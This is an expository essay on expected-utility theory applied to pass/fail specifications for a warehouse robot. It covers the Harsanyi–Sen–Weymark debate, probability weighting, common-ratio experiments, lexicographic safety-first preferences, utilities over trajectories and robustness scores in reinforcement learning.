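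Amartya Sen and John Weymark rejected that interpretation, and Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish their objections. Sen's objection is that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities". It adds up numbers that describe preferences over lotteries, and nothing shows that these numbers measure well-being. Weymark argued in 1991 that the theory equally permits any increasing transform of the individual utilities, so whether the overall value is a plain sum depends on an "arbitrary" choice of representation. Suppose two people's requirements are satisfied with probabilities p and q, and p + q represents the overall ranking. If we instead record each person's value as a square, v = p² and w = q², the same ranking is represented by √v + √w, which is not linear in v and w even though nobody's preferences have changed.

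Sen's objection does not apply to one person with a pass/fail requirement. If an independent measure of well-being assigns 3 to violation and 10 to satisfaction, and u assigns them 0 and 1, then well-being is 3 + 7u. Any other measure that puts satisfaction higher is also a positive affine transform of u. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, discusses ways to measure well-being without lotteries, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or using whatever quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness. With only two outcomes, either method would yield a single difference and so could not conflict with u. Sen's objection can apply only if there is a third outcome, or if someone wants to compare the first person's 7 units with a second person's.

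Weymark's point holds even with only two outcomes, because it also applies to the value of a lottery between them. If violation is worth 3 and satisfaction 10, the ranking still does not determine the value of a 0.95 chance of satisfaction. Both 3 + 7p and 3 + 7p², where p is the probability of satisfaction, fit the ranking.

### Replies from measurement theory and from language

John Broome and Mathias Risse answered Sen with arguments from formal measurement theory, which studies how numbers can represent a structure of relations and operations. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that one of their proposals is based on a real feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denied that it gives a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal. He also argued that another of Broome's proposals adds a strength-of-preference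 relation to the axioms of expected utility.

One argument from measurement theory is that a scale should represent mixing as well as ranking. Just as the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths, the value of a mixture should be the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts. On this view, √p and p² represent the ranking but not the mixing.

The score p² can also represent mixing if we take the square roots of the two scores, average them and square the result. For A and C this gives ((0.90 + 0.99)/2)² = 0.8930, the correct score for the coin toss. Similarly, if we recorded the exponential of each length, we would multiply where we now add. So we discover that there is a scale on which ordinary averaging works, but reporting values on that scale is a convention we adopt for convenience. When there are many outcomes, the existence of such a scale is a substantive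 fact about a person's preferences, but when there are only two, p is such a scale for anyone who prefers satisfaction.

Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi differently. They assume an observer who ranks riskless options by the sum of people's well-being and extends this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and respects unanimity. The observer's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is then an increasing function of total well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also a weighted sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, each of which is an increasing function of that person's well-being. Setting these two expressions equal gives the equation that Radó and Baker solved. All the functions in it must be affine, so each person's utility is an affine function of their well-being.

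The form is therefore no longer arbitrary for someone who already adds well-being and accepts the axioms for risk. The result supports only a weighted sum, because the observer in Harsanyi's theorem may give some people more weight than others. It also requires well-being to vary continuously, and a pass/fail measure does not.

Greaves thinks much of the dispute between Sen and Harsanyi is about words. Sen wrote as if "well-being" already had a definite scale that people could know by introspection. Harsanyi thought the only meaningful scale was the one derived from choices under risk, and dismissed Sen's terminology as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves rejects both attitudes and suggests that the word "well-being" was never precise enough to determine a scale. Similarly, if one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, it might have twice the side length, twice the face area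 or twice the volume. Ordinary usage determines which package is bigger but not which ratio is meant. If "well-being" was similarly indeterminate, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by tying it to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

The question of how much better policy C is than B has two correct answers. C succeeds in four more runs out of every hundred, and it fails one fifth as often. The two measures always agree on which policy is better. If "how much better" is defined by expected utility, the first answer is the right one to use. An engineer who prefers the second then has reason to state which scale they are using, but can still use it.

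### When p and p² count as the same objective

The distinction between a ranking and a form also affects current work on machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually maximises its expected return, the total reward it collects. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop methods for objectives that depend on the whole probability distribution of the return in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. An objective assigns a number to each distribution, and they define it as an expected utility if that number equals the expected value of some fixed function of the return. In their version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they correctly limit the uniqueness clause to functions in expected-utility form. They infer from that clause that an objective cannot be equivalent to both an expected utility and a non-expected utility.

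Let the warehouse robot's return be 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that it does. The objective p is an expected utility, with utility function f(x) = x. The objective p² is not, because matching it at p = 0 and p = 1 requires f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, which makes the expected value of f equal to p, and p differs from p² whenever 0 < p < 1. Yet the two objectives rank all policies the same way, because p² increases with p on [0, 1]. If "equivalent" means "gives the same ranking", then p² is equivalent to an expected utility without being one, so this kind of equivalence does not imply that an objective is affine in p.

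An objective can fail to be an expected utility in two senses. The function of p may lack the expected-utility form, or the ranking it produces may have no representation in that form. The paper gives an example of the second kind, an objective that equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. If failure returns −1 and success returns 0, this objective gives 1 to policies that are certain to succeed and 0 to all others, so it ranks satisfaction probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 as equally good. No increasing transformation can turn it into an expected utility, because its ranking violates independence.

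One of the paper's theorems conflates the two senses. Under the theorem, K must be an expected utility if it meets two conditions. The first is that K respects mixtures, meaning that if each part of one mixture scores at least as high as the corresponding part of another, so does the whole. The second is that K never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution. The proof finds an expected utility u that ranks distributions as K does, then appeals to uniqueness to conclude that K = a·u + b. That last step is valid only if K already averages over mixtures.

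A counterexample is the objective that clips returns to between 0 and 1, takes their expected value and squares it. It respects mixtures because it ranks distributions by that expected value, and it meets the second condition because squaring numbers between 0 and 1 at most doubles the differences between them. But an even chance of returning 0 or 1 scores ¼, while the average of the scores for a certain 0 and a certain 1 is ½. The proof does establish that K is a strictly increasing function of an expected utility. K and u therefore have the same maximisers, which is enough for choosing a policy but does not justify averaging K's values over a coin toss.

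## What a third outcome adds

So far, stopping short of the loading bay and driving into the aisle have both counted as failure. Suppose the engineers now separate them, so that a run ends in success, a safe stop or an accident, and they prefer the outcomes in that order. They can still give an accident utility 0 and success utility 1, because the zero and the unit of the scale are free choices. Those choices fix the scale, so the engineers' preferences determine the safe stop's utility.

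### Measuring the middle outcome

Offer one engineer a choice between a safe stop for certain and a gamble that ends in success with probability q and in an accident otherwise. With q near 1 the engineer takes the gamble, and with q near 0 the engineer prefers the safe stop. As with Rome in the earlier holiday example, exactly one value of q makes the two options equally good. If the engineer's answer is 0.97, the expected-utility form gives

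u(safe stop) = 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97.

On the earlier scale from −900 to 100, the same answer puts a safe stop at 70. On both scales, the step from accident to safe stop is about 32 times the step from safe stop to success (0.97 against 0.03, or 970 against 30), and no positive affine change of scale alters that ratio. A colleague who answers 0.75 has a ratio of 3. With two outcomes, every ratio on the scale came from the probabilities of the policies. This one comes from the engineer, so it is the first fact about strength of preference that the scale records. (Strictly, it records which gambles the engineer will accept. Whether that also measures how much better one outcome is than another is what Sen and Harsanyi disagreed about.)

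The utility of a safe stop affects which policy the engineer should choose. Suppose policy D succeeds with probability 0.95, stops safely with probability 0.04 and causes an accident with probability 0.01. Policy E succeeds with probability 0.97 and otherwise causes an accident. If a safe stop is worth 0.97, D is worth 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.97 = 0.989 and E is worth 0.97. D is better whenever a safe stop is worth more than 0.5. A pass/fail specification that counts a safe stop as a failure gives it the same utility as an accident, so it ranks E above D even though E causes three times as many accidents.

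Taking the square root of the outcome utilities was harmless with two outcomes. With a third outcome, it raises the utility of the safe stop from 0.97 to 0.985, so the engineer would turn down a 0.98 chance of success that they accepted before.

Once the engineer has answered one question, expected utility predicts all their other choices among these outcomes. For instance, a 0.1 chance of a safe stop should be as good as a 0.097 chance of success, with an accident otherwise in both cases. If the engineer disagrees, no choice of utilities will fit both answers.

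### Weighted probabilities

People might disagree because they don't treat probabilities as given. *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* (Abdellaoui, 2002) traces this idea to experiments that Preston and Baratta published in 1948, which suggested that people act on "decision weights" instead of probabilities. A weighting function w turns each probability into a decision weight, and it is continuous and strictly increasing, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1.

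Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a widely used family of these functions from axioms about preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

As α approaches 1, w(p) approaches p. For smaller α, w(p) is greater than p when p is below 1/e (about 0.37) and less than p when p is higher, so the function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The examples use α = ½, which gives w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)).

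Prelec's main axiom concerns prizes that require several independent wins in a row. If two pairs of gambles show a certain pattern of indifference, the pattern must still hold when each gamble has to be won N times and the prizes are adjusted. The formula has this property because raising p to the power N multiplies −ln p by N, so w(p^N) = w(p)^(N^α).

Several theories of the 1970s applied a weighting function to the probability of each outcome separately, which can make a worse lottery score higher than a better one. A 0.1 chance of success has weight w(0.1) = 0.219. Suppose half of those successes come a second late and are worth 0.99 instead of 1. Each half has probability 0.05 and weight 0.177, so the lottery with the delay scores 0.177 + 0.99 × 0.177 = 0.353, compared with 0.219 without it.

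In 1982 John Quiggin avoided the problem by weighting the probability of getting an outcome *or anything better*. Theories of this form are called rank-dependent utility. For the robot, with accident at 0 and success at 1, the formula is

value = u(safe stop) · w(probability of no accident) + [1 − u(safe stop)] · w(probability of success).

The first term accounts for the value of reaching at least a safe stop, and the second adds the extra value of success. If w(p) = p, their sum is expected utility. The same method gives 0.99 × 0.219 + 0.01 × 0.177 = 0.2189 for the late deliveries, slightly below the 0.2193 for arriving on time.

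With only success and accident as outcomes, the value reduces to w(p), another increasing function of p. No choice between pass/fail lotteries can therefore show whether someone weights probabilities. Wakker (1996) observes in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* that with two levels of outcome, the decision maker only compares how likely the better one is.

Policies A, B and C have weights of 0.723, 0.797 and 0.905. Like −ln(1 − p), this function makes the improvement from B to C larger than the one from A to B without changing any choice.

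Abdellaoui's axioms lead to the same conclusion, although they replace independence with two weaker conditions. One is stochastic dominance, which says that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one is an improvement. The other says, roughly, that whether raising one probability matters more than raising another doesn't depend on which outcomes are used to compare them. With two outcomes, stochastic dominance is the same as monotonicity, which is equivalent to independence for anyone who prefers success, so the weaker axioms allow no preferences that independence rules out.

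The equivalence requires known probabilities. Wakker constructs a rank-dependent ranking of bets that pay 1 or 0 depending on which of five possible states occurs. No assignment of probabilities to the states can reproduce this ranking.

### A common-ratio example

Suppose a safe stop has a utility of 0.75. The engineer first chooses between a certain safe stop and a 0.9 chance of success, then between a 0.1 chance of a safe stop and a 0.09 chance of success. In each option, any remaining probability is the chance of an accident.

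| Option | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop for certain | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 chance of success | 0.900 | 0.723 |
| 0.1 chance of a safe stop | 0.075 | 0.164 |
| 0.09 chance of success | 0.090 | 0.212 |

Under expected utility, the engineer takes the chance of success in both choices. Under rank-dependent utility, the engineer takes the certain safe stop in the first choice and the chance of success in the second. This switch is called the common-ratio effect because the chances of success and of a safe stop in the second pair are those in the first multiplied by the same number, here one tenth.

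The switch violates independence. Suppose the robot's brakes have failed with probability 0.9, in which case an accident will follow whatever the engineers choose. If the brakes work, the engineers face the first choice. Before anyone checks the brakes, their options have the same outcome probabilities as those in the second choice. Each option in the second pair is therefore a mixture of its counterpart in the first pair, with probability 0.1, and a certain accident, with probability 0.9, so independence requires the same preference in both choices.

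Expected utility cannot produce the switch, whatever the utility of the safe stop. Under expected utility, the safe stop is better in the first choice if u(safe stop) exceeds 0.9, and in the second if 0.1 × u(safe stop) exceeds 0.09, which is the same condition. With Prelec's function, the threshold is 0.723 in the first choice and w(0.09)/w(0.1) = 0.966 in the second, and anyone whose utility for the safe stop lies between them switches. This range depends on α. At α = 0.65, which Prelec uses in one illustration, it runs from about 0.79 to 0.95, so an engineer who values a safe stop at 0.75 would no longer switch.

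Prelec's explanation is that a fixed ratio between two probabilities matters less as both get smaller. Someone might prefer a certain $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, yet prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. The larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one in both choices, but the difference between one and two in a million is much less noticeable than the difference between a coin toss and certainty.

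Probability weighting also changes the measured utility of the safe stop. For the engineer who was indifferent at a 0.97 chance of success, that utility is 0.97 only if expected utility is correct. Under rank-dependent utility with this w, the same answer implies a utility of w(0.97) = 0.84, and the ratio of the two steps falls from 32 to about 5. We can't determine which figure is right from a single indifference.

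### The triangle

Economists often draw three-outcome lotteries as points in a right-angled triangle named after Jacob Marschak and Mark Machina. Here, the horizontal axis shows the probability of an accident, and the vertical axis shows the probability of success. The remaining probability is that of a safe stop. The right-angled corner at the bottom left represents a guaranteed safe stop, the top corner represents guaranteed success, and the bottom-right corner represents a guaranteed accident.

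Each edge contains the lotteries over two of the three outcomes. There are no accidents on the vertical edge and no successes on the horizontal one. On the sloping edge a safe stop never happens, so that edge is the pass/fail interval of the two-outcome theory. Anyone who satisfies monotonicity ranks the lotteries on an edge by how close they are to its better end, so such people can disagree only when they compare lotteries that don't lie on the same edge.

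An indifference curve joins lotteries that someone considers equally good. Under expected utility these curves are straight, parallel lines, with slope

u(safe stop) / [1 − u(safe stop)].

When a safe stop has a utility of 0.97, the slope is about 32. This engineer accepts one more percentage point of accidents only if success also rises by about 32 points, with both increases replacing safe stops. When the utility is 0.75, the slope is 3.

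The first common-ratio choice is between the bottom-left corner and a point on the sloping edge, and the line joining them has slope 9. The options in the second choice are joined by a parallel line, a tenth as long, near the accident corner. If the indifference curves are straight, parallel and steeper than 9, an agent chooses the safe stop both times. If they are flatter, it chooses the chance of success both times. With Prelec's function, a certain safe stop worth 0.75 is as good as a 0.921 chance of success, and the line joining those two points has slope 11.6. A 0.1 chance of a safe stop is as good as a 0.038 chance of success, and the line joining those points has slope of about 0.6.

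Straightness and parallelism of indifference curves can fail separately. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014) prove in *The Two Faces of Independence* that independence is equivalent to betweenness and homotheticity together. Betweenness requires straight indifference curves, so a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. Homotheticity requires that mixing two equally good lotteries with the worst outcome, in the same proportion, leaves them equally good. A common-ratio problem tests only homotheticity.

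Replacing p with p² only changes the labels when there are two outcomes, but it can change what the engineer chooses when there is a third. The weighting function w(p) = p² passes every common-ratio test, because scaling both probabilities by one tenth multiplies both weights by one hundredth, yet it violates independence. If a safe stop is worth 0.81, a certain safe stop is exactly as good as a 0.9 chance of success. A fair coin toss between them avoids an accident with probability 0.95 and succeeds with probability 0.45, so its value is 0.81 × 0.95² + 0.19 × 0.45², or about 0.77. Independence requires the toss to be as good as either option, but the engineer likes it less.

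In a laboratory experiment, Burghart and colleagues had participants choose among three-outcome lotteries with various rates of exchange between probabilities. About a third satisfied independence. Another third violated it but satisfied homotheticity, and therefore violated betweenness. The rest violated both independence and homotheticity.

### An experiment with the same probabilities

Randomly chosen lotteries are a poor test of independence. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) proves that if the experimenter draws the prizes from a continuous range, the answers will fit expected utility with probability one, whatever people choose. This is because each new prize brings a new utility that can be set to fit the answers. A useful test has to repeat outcomes across pairs of choices where, under expected utility, one choice constrains the other.

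McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, recruited 2,102 people online for such a test. In one task, participants stated the prize that would make a 90% chance of winning it as good as $27 for sure. In another, they stated the prize that would make a 9% chance of winning it as good as a 10% chance of $27. They answered by marking a switching point on a list of prizes that rose in $1 steps. One participant in five received a bonus based on a randomly chosen decision.

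Expected utility requires the same prize in both tasks. If winning nothing has utility 0 and the prize is H, the first indifference means u(27) = 0.9 × u(H), and the second means 0.1 × u(27) = 0.09 × u(H), which is the same equation multiplied by 0.1. The 430 people who faced this pair asked for $40.37 on average in the first task and $34.37 in the second. In the second task, 291 people asked for less, as the common-ratio effect predicts, 84 asked for more and 55 gave the same answer.

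The average difference of $6 shrank when the experimenters scaled the probabilities down less severely. It was $4.22 when they cut both probabilities to a fifth of their original values, $2.23 at three tenths and $1.16 at a half, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Answers were also noisy. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that only about 31% of the variation in these differences reflected lasting differences between people, on average across all 20 combinations of probabilities in the experiment.

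In another set of tasks, participants wanted a 50% chance of about $38 before they would give up a certain $15. When they kept an 80% chance of $15 and exchanged only the other 20% for the gamble, giving them a 10% chance of the prize, $29 was enough. Many participants evidently liked mixtures of a sure payment and a gamble. Together with the other patterns in the data, this contradicts both expected utility and the standard versions of rank-dependent utility, which weight probabilities.

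Researchers disagree about how common the common-ratio effect is. Most earlier experiments asked people to choose between lotteries, and random errors in those choices can look like the effect. Scaling both probabilities down shrinks the difference in expected utility, so errors reverse more choices in the scaled-down pair. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking 900 people for valuations instead, and found no systematic common-ratio preference.

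In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that valuations can mislead too, because under broad assumptions about errors almost any average valuations are compatible with expected utility. They count an effect only when the majority choice changes between the two pairs. By that stricter test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 study's data, each appears in 10% of cases. Both groups find that the effect is strongest near the probabilities of the classic problems, which, like the brake example, include a certain option and a large reduction in both chances.

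### An agent that puts safety first

Suppose the engineers refuse to accept any added chance of an accident in return for more successes. They rank policies by accident probability and use success probability only to break ties. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, formalize this attitude as an axiom called Safety First: a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery with none. The engineers prefer success to a safe stop and a safe stop to an accident, so continuity requires some gamble between success and an accident that is exactly as good as a safe stop. But they prefer the safe stop at every probability of success below 1, even 0.999999, and prefer the gamble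 at 1. Since no probability makes them indifferent, asking for one cannot measure the safe stop's utility.

These engineers' preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that expected utility can represent preferences without continuity if each outcome's utility is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough when there is a single unsafe outcome. We can give success (0, 1), a safe stop (0, 0) and an accident (−1, 0). A policy with accident probability a and success probability b then has expected utility (−a, b). The engineers compare policies by the first number and use the second only to break ties.

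The second number for an accident is arbitrary. Replacing (−1, 0) with (−1, −50) changes no comparison, because the second number matters only between policies with equal accident probabilities, and the replacement changes their expected second numbers by the same amount. The scale therefore doesn't measure how bad an accident is in units of success.

No assignment of a single number to each lottery can represent this ranking, even if the numbers don't have to be expected utilities. For each accident probability strictly between 0 and 1, the lottery with the highest chance of success would need a larger number than the lottery with no chance of success. The gaps between these pairs of numbers can't overlap for different accident probabilities, so each gap would contain a different fraction. But there are more accident probabilities between 0 and 1 than fractions.

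A single number can work for a finite list of policies. If any two accident probabilities on the list are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, the score b − Ka gives the same ranking for any K above 1,000. On the 0-to-1 scale, a safe stop then has a utility above about 0.999. Choices among those policies can't show whether the engineers refuse all trade-offs or only very unfavourable ones.

Unlike a lexicographic ranking, a fixed limit on accidents violates independence. Suppose the engineers reject any policy whose accident probability exceeds 0.05 and rank the others by their probability of success. They prefer a certain safe stop to a gamble with a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of an accident. If we mix each option equally with a safe stop, the gamble becomes a 0.45 chance of success and a 0.05 chance of an accident, with a safe stop otherwise. This meets the limit, so the engineers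 now prefer it to the certain safe stop. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, the best policy under such a limit may need to choose actions at random, while a lexicographic planner in a finite problem has an optimal policy that never does, under a mild condition on how it discounts later rewards.

With only two outcomes, the lexicographic engineers rank policies the same way as anyone else who prefers success. If every run ends in success or an accident, minimising accidents also maximises successes, so the engineers rank A, B and C by p. The same holds on the other edges of the triangle. A third option, such as leaving the robot in its dock, reveals the difference. If policy C's failures are all accidents, these engineers will leave the robot in its dock, even if C fails only once in a million runs.

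## The premise that only satisfied or violated matters

The two-outcome theory ranks lotteries over success and failure, but a policy produces a distribution over trajectories. The robot might take the north corridor or the south one, wait for a forklift, scrape a shelf or circle forever. The theory applies only if the engineers are willing to treat each trajectory as just a success or a failure.

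The premise is that x ∼ y whenever x and y are trajectories certain to occur and both satisfy the specification or both violate it. The four axioms don't imply this, because someone could satisfy all four and give each trajectory a different utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to lotteries over trajectories and point out that, without further assumptions, it treats every trajectory as a separate entity.

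### Replacing trajectories one at a time

Suppose policy A can produce only four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Probability | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor to the bay | 0.60 | Satisfied |
| South corridor to the bay | 0.30 | Satisfied |
| Into the aisle | 0.04 | Violated |
| Circling forever | 0.06 | Violated |

Independence implies that replacing one part of a mixture with something equally good gives an equally good mixture. Policy A puts weight 0.30 on the south route and weight 0.70 on a lottery R over the other three trajectories. The two successful routes are equally good, so

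0.30 south + 0.70 R ∼ 0.30 north + 0.70 R.

The lottery on the right gives the north route a total probability of 0.90. Replacing the circling run with the aisle run in the same way gives a lottery with probability 0.90 on the north route and 0.10 on the aisle. By transitivity, policy A is exactly as good as this lottery, which depends on A only through its satisfaction probability. The procedure works for any policy with finitely many possible trajectories. If the north route is better than the aisle, it follows from the two-outcome argument that all such policies rank by p.

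With only two outcomes, transitivity followed from independence, but here the engineers have to assume it. Without transitivity, they could prefer each of the two successful routes over the aisle and still regard a coin toss between those routes as no better than the aisle. They still don't need to assume completeness or continuity, because a ranking by p has both properties.

### When no single trajectory has positive probability

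Suppose the robot's wheels slip left or right with equal probability, independently at every step, forever. Any particular sequence of n slips has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each infinite trajectory has probability zero. The replacement procedure can't begin because no single trajectory has any probability to move.

Probabilities in such a system belong to sets of trajectories. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) sets out the standard construction, in which the set of trajectories that share a given beginning has a probability, and so does any set built by combining such sets in countably many steps. If the robot has finitely many positions and moves, only countably many finite routes reach the bay without entering the aisle. The set of satisfying trajectories therefore has a probability, p, even if each of its members has probability zero.

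But the four axioms and indifference within each class don't require anyone to rank such policies by p. Let d(P) be the share of a distribution P that is not concentrated on single trajectories, meaning 1 minus the sum of all the probabilities that P gives to individual trajectories. It is 0 for the four-trajectory policy and 1 for the robot with slipping wheels. Now define

U(P) = P(satisfied) + ½ · d(P).

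A mixture gives each trajectory the weighted average of the probabilities its components give that trajectory. A mixture's d is therefore the weighted average of its components' d, and the same holds for U, so ranking by U satisfies all four axioms. The ranking is also consistent with both halves of the premise, because any trajectory that is certain to occur has d = 0, which makes its value 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. But a policy with slipping wheels that succeeds half the time has value 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while policy A has value 0.9, so someone who ranks by U prefers the policy that succeeds less often. Their choices between finite lotteries could not reveal that they rank by U rather than p, because the two are equal for every finite lottery.

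*Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) gives a similar example. The outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, with utility −1 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half. The value of a distribution counts only outcomes that individually have positive probability. A uniform distribution over the upper half gives each outcome probability 0, so its value is 0, although every outcome in that half has utility 1.

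### The dominance condition

Fishburn closes the gap with a dominance condition that compares a distribution P with a single outcome. Suppose P is certain to produce a trajectory from some set. If every trajectory in the set is at least as good as y, P must be at least as good as y. If every one is at most as good as z, P must be at most as good as z. The function U violates the second requirement because it assigns 1.5 to a policy with slipping wheels that always succeeds, while every trajectory that policy can produce has value 1.

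With dominance, the pass/fail case needs only two replacements, however many trajectories there are. Let s be any satisfying trajectory and v any violating one. Split P into its distribution given satisfaction and its distribution given violation:

P = p · P(given satisfied) + (1 − p) · P(given violated).

Every trajectory that the first part can produce is as good as s, so by dominance the first part is also as good as s. Similarly, the second part is as good as v. Independence then gives P ∼ ps + (1 − p)v. (If p is 0 or 1, there is only one part.) The proof assumes that the preference also ranks the two conditional distributions.

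Fishburn's general theorem also needs countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities. Without that rule, he constructs a ranking that passes the dominance test but isn't an expected utility. Its outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with utilities that rise towards 1 without reaching it, and it gives a bonus to distributions whose probability lies beyond every finite outcome. A pass/fail requirement has no endless series of better outcomes, so the proof above works without countable additivity. Bounded utility, another topic of the general theory, is automatic here because there are only two utilities. (Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, later gave axioms that don't force utility to be bounded.)

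The wording of the dominance condition matters because the function U satisfies a weaker version, which applies only when every trajectory in the set is strictly better than y, or strictly worse than z. Fishburn's example with the numbers from 0 to 1 also satisfies this weaker version.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose a stronger condition for infinite trajectories, the sure-thing principle, which compares a lottery's possible outcomes with any other lottery and not just with a single outcome. They suggest that the original theorem is sufficient when the set of outcomes is countable. Fishburn shows that even with countably many outcomes, some form of dominance is necessary if a single lottery can have infinitely many possible outcomes. The weaker version, which compares only with a single outcome, is enough as long as some outcome is better than another.

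Requiring continuity, so that trajectories that agree for a long time have similar value, does not close the gap in general because it can conflict with the premise. Suppose a robot must dock, and it circles the warehouse n times before doing so. It succeeds for every n, but as n grows its trajectory approaches endless circling, which is a failure. Continuity would make endless circling as good as docking. Continuity does close the gap for requirements that every run settles within a fixed number of steps, such as "reach the bay within 500 moves", because finite lotteries with the same p can approximate any distribution.

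Bowling and colleagues compare policies by the finite histories they produce rather than by infinite trajectories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, its distribution over histories is always at least as good. Suppose one policy halves the chance that the robot is still undocked at each step, and a second cuts that chance to a third of its previous value. Both dock eventually with probability 1, but the second is more likely to have docked by any given step, so it is strictly better under this rule. The rule breaks ties in p by speed, which the pass/fail premise doesn't allow.

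### What the premise excludes

The premise excludes more than speed. Docking after an hour is as good as docking after a minute, and stopping a centimetre short of the bay is as bad as never leaving the charger. Entering the aisle for a second counts the same as spending the afternoon there, and frightening someone counts the same as injuring them. Energy, wear and noise don't matter unless the specification mentions them.

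The engineers can add some of these concerns to the specification. "Dock within five minutes" separates the one-minute run from the one-hour run. But it also treats a run of five minutes and one second the same as the one-hour run, and a run of four minutes and fifty-nine seconds the same as the one-minute run. Each added clause introduces another sharp boundary, so it can't represent a concern that grows gradually.

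The premise allows a specification to require any manner of performance that its language can describe, but it rules out partial credit. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh separately study the condition that only the end result matters, which they call path-obliviousness. Under this condition, two runs with the same start and end are equally good. Their examples of activities that fit it include chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, as opposed to diving, gymnastics and figure skating, where the manner of the performance counts. The robot's requirement violates path-obliviousness, because one of two runs that end at the bay may have crossed the aisle first.

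Someone who rejects the premise can still satisfy the four axioms, but then needs more than two utilities, as with the safe stop. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, minimise an expected "dissatisfaction score" that can take more than two values. Their language allows instructions such as "reach the bay, or if that is impossible, the charger". Here the scores are 1/3 for the bay, 2/3 for the charger and 1 for neither. If we rescale them so that the bay has utility 1 and neither has utility 0, the charger has utility 1/2, a number that comes from counting the options on the list. Engineers who would give up certainly reaching the charger only for at least a 0.9 chance of reaching the bay need a different score.

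### Robustness scores

Engineers who care about margins often use a robustness score, which measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a specification. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) uses signal temporal logic, whose formulas can include limits on physical quantities. If a formula requires a quantity to be below a limit, its score is the limit minus the quantity. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the overall score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

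In one example, a robot has to keep visiting certain regions of a map. One path passes through the middle of the regions and scores 0.3. Another barely enters one of them and scores 0.05. Both satisfy the requirement, so under the pass/fail premise they are equally good.

Maximizing satisfaction probability and maximizing expected robustness can favor different policies. Suppose one policy always has a robustness of 0.05, and another has a robustness of 0.3 with probability 0.9 and −0.05 with probability 0.1. The first has a higher satisfaction probability (1 versus 0.9), but the second has a higher expected robustness (0.265 versus 0.05). Both objectives satisfy the four axioms, since each is the expected value of a function of the trajectory. They differ only in whether they treat all trajectories in the same class, satisfying or violating, as equally good.

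Jones and colleagues give two practical reasons to maximise expected robustness. First, if no policy can satisfy the specification, every policy has p = 0, so maximising p cannot rank them, but maximising robustness still selects the policy that comes closest. Second, robustness can help a learning algorithm. In simulated navigation tasks with limited training episodes, policies learned by maximising expected robustness sometimes had both higher expected robustness and higher satisfaction probability than those learned by maximising p. Jones and colleagues also prove that for certain systems, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability.

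The second reason applies even if nobody values margins for their own sake, since the score may only be a training aid. But a training aid can change the best policy. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a marathon runner rewarded for improving on the previous day's time. Unless getting slower carries a matching penalty, the best strategy is to get worse and improve again repeatedly. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they have the form of a difference in "potential" between successive states, so that they cancel out over any cycle.

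A robustness score also depends on the units of its conditions. If the robot has to stay a metre clear of shelves and below a certain speed, the score for "and" is the lower of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second. Measuring distance in centimetres multiplies the first margin by 100. This can change which margin is lower, and therefore which policy scores best. Satisfaction probability doesn't depend on units, because changing them doesn't change which trajectories satisfy the specification.

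### Two specifications

Suppose the engineers have two requirements: the robot must make its delivery and finish with enough charge for the next job. Each trajectory now has one of four results: both, delivery only, charge only or neither. Let p₁ be the probability of a delivery and p₂ the probability of enough charge.

A linked policy satisfies both requirements with probability 0.5 and neither otherwise. A split policy always satisfies exactly one, and each is equally likely. Both policies have p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, but engineers with different needs value them differently.

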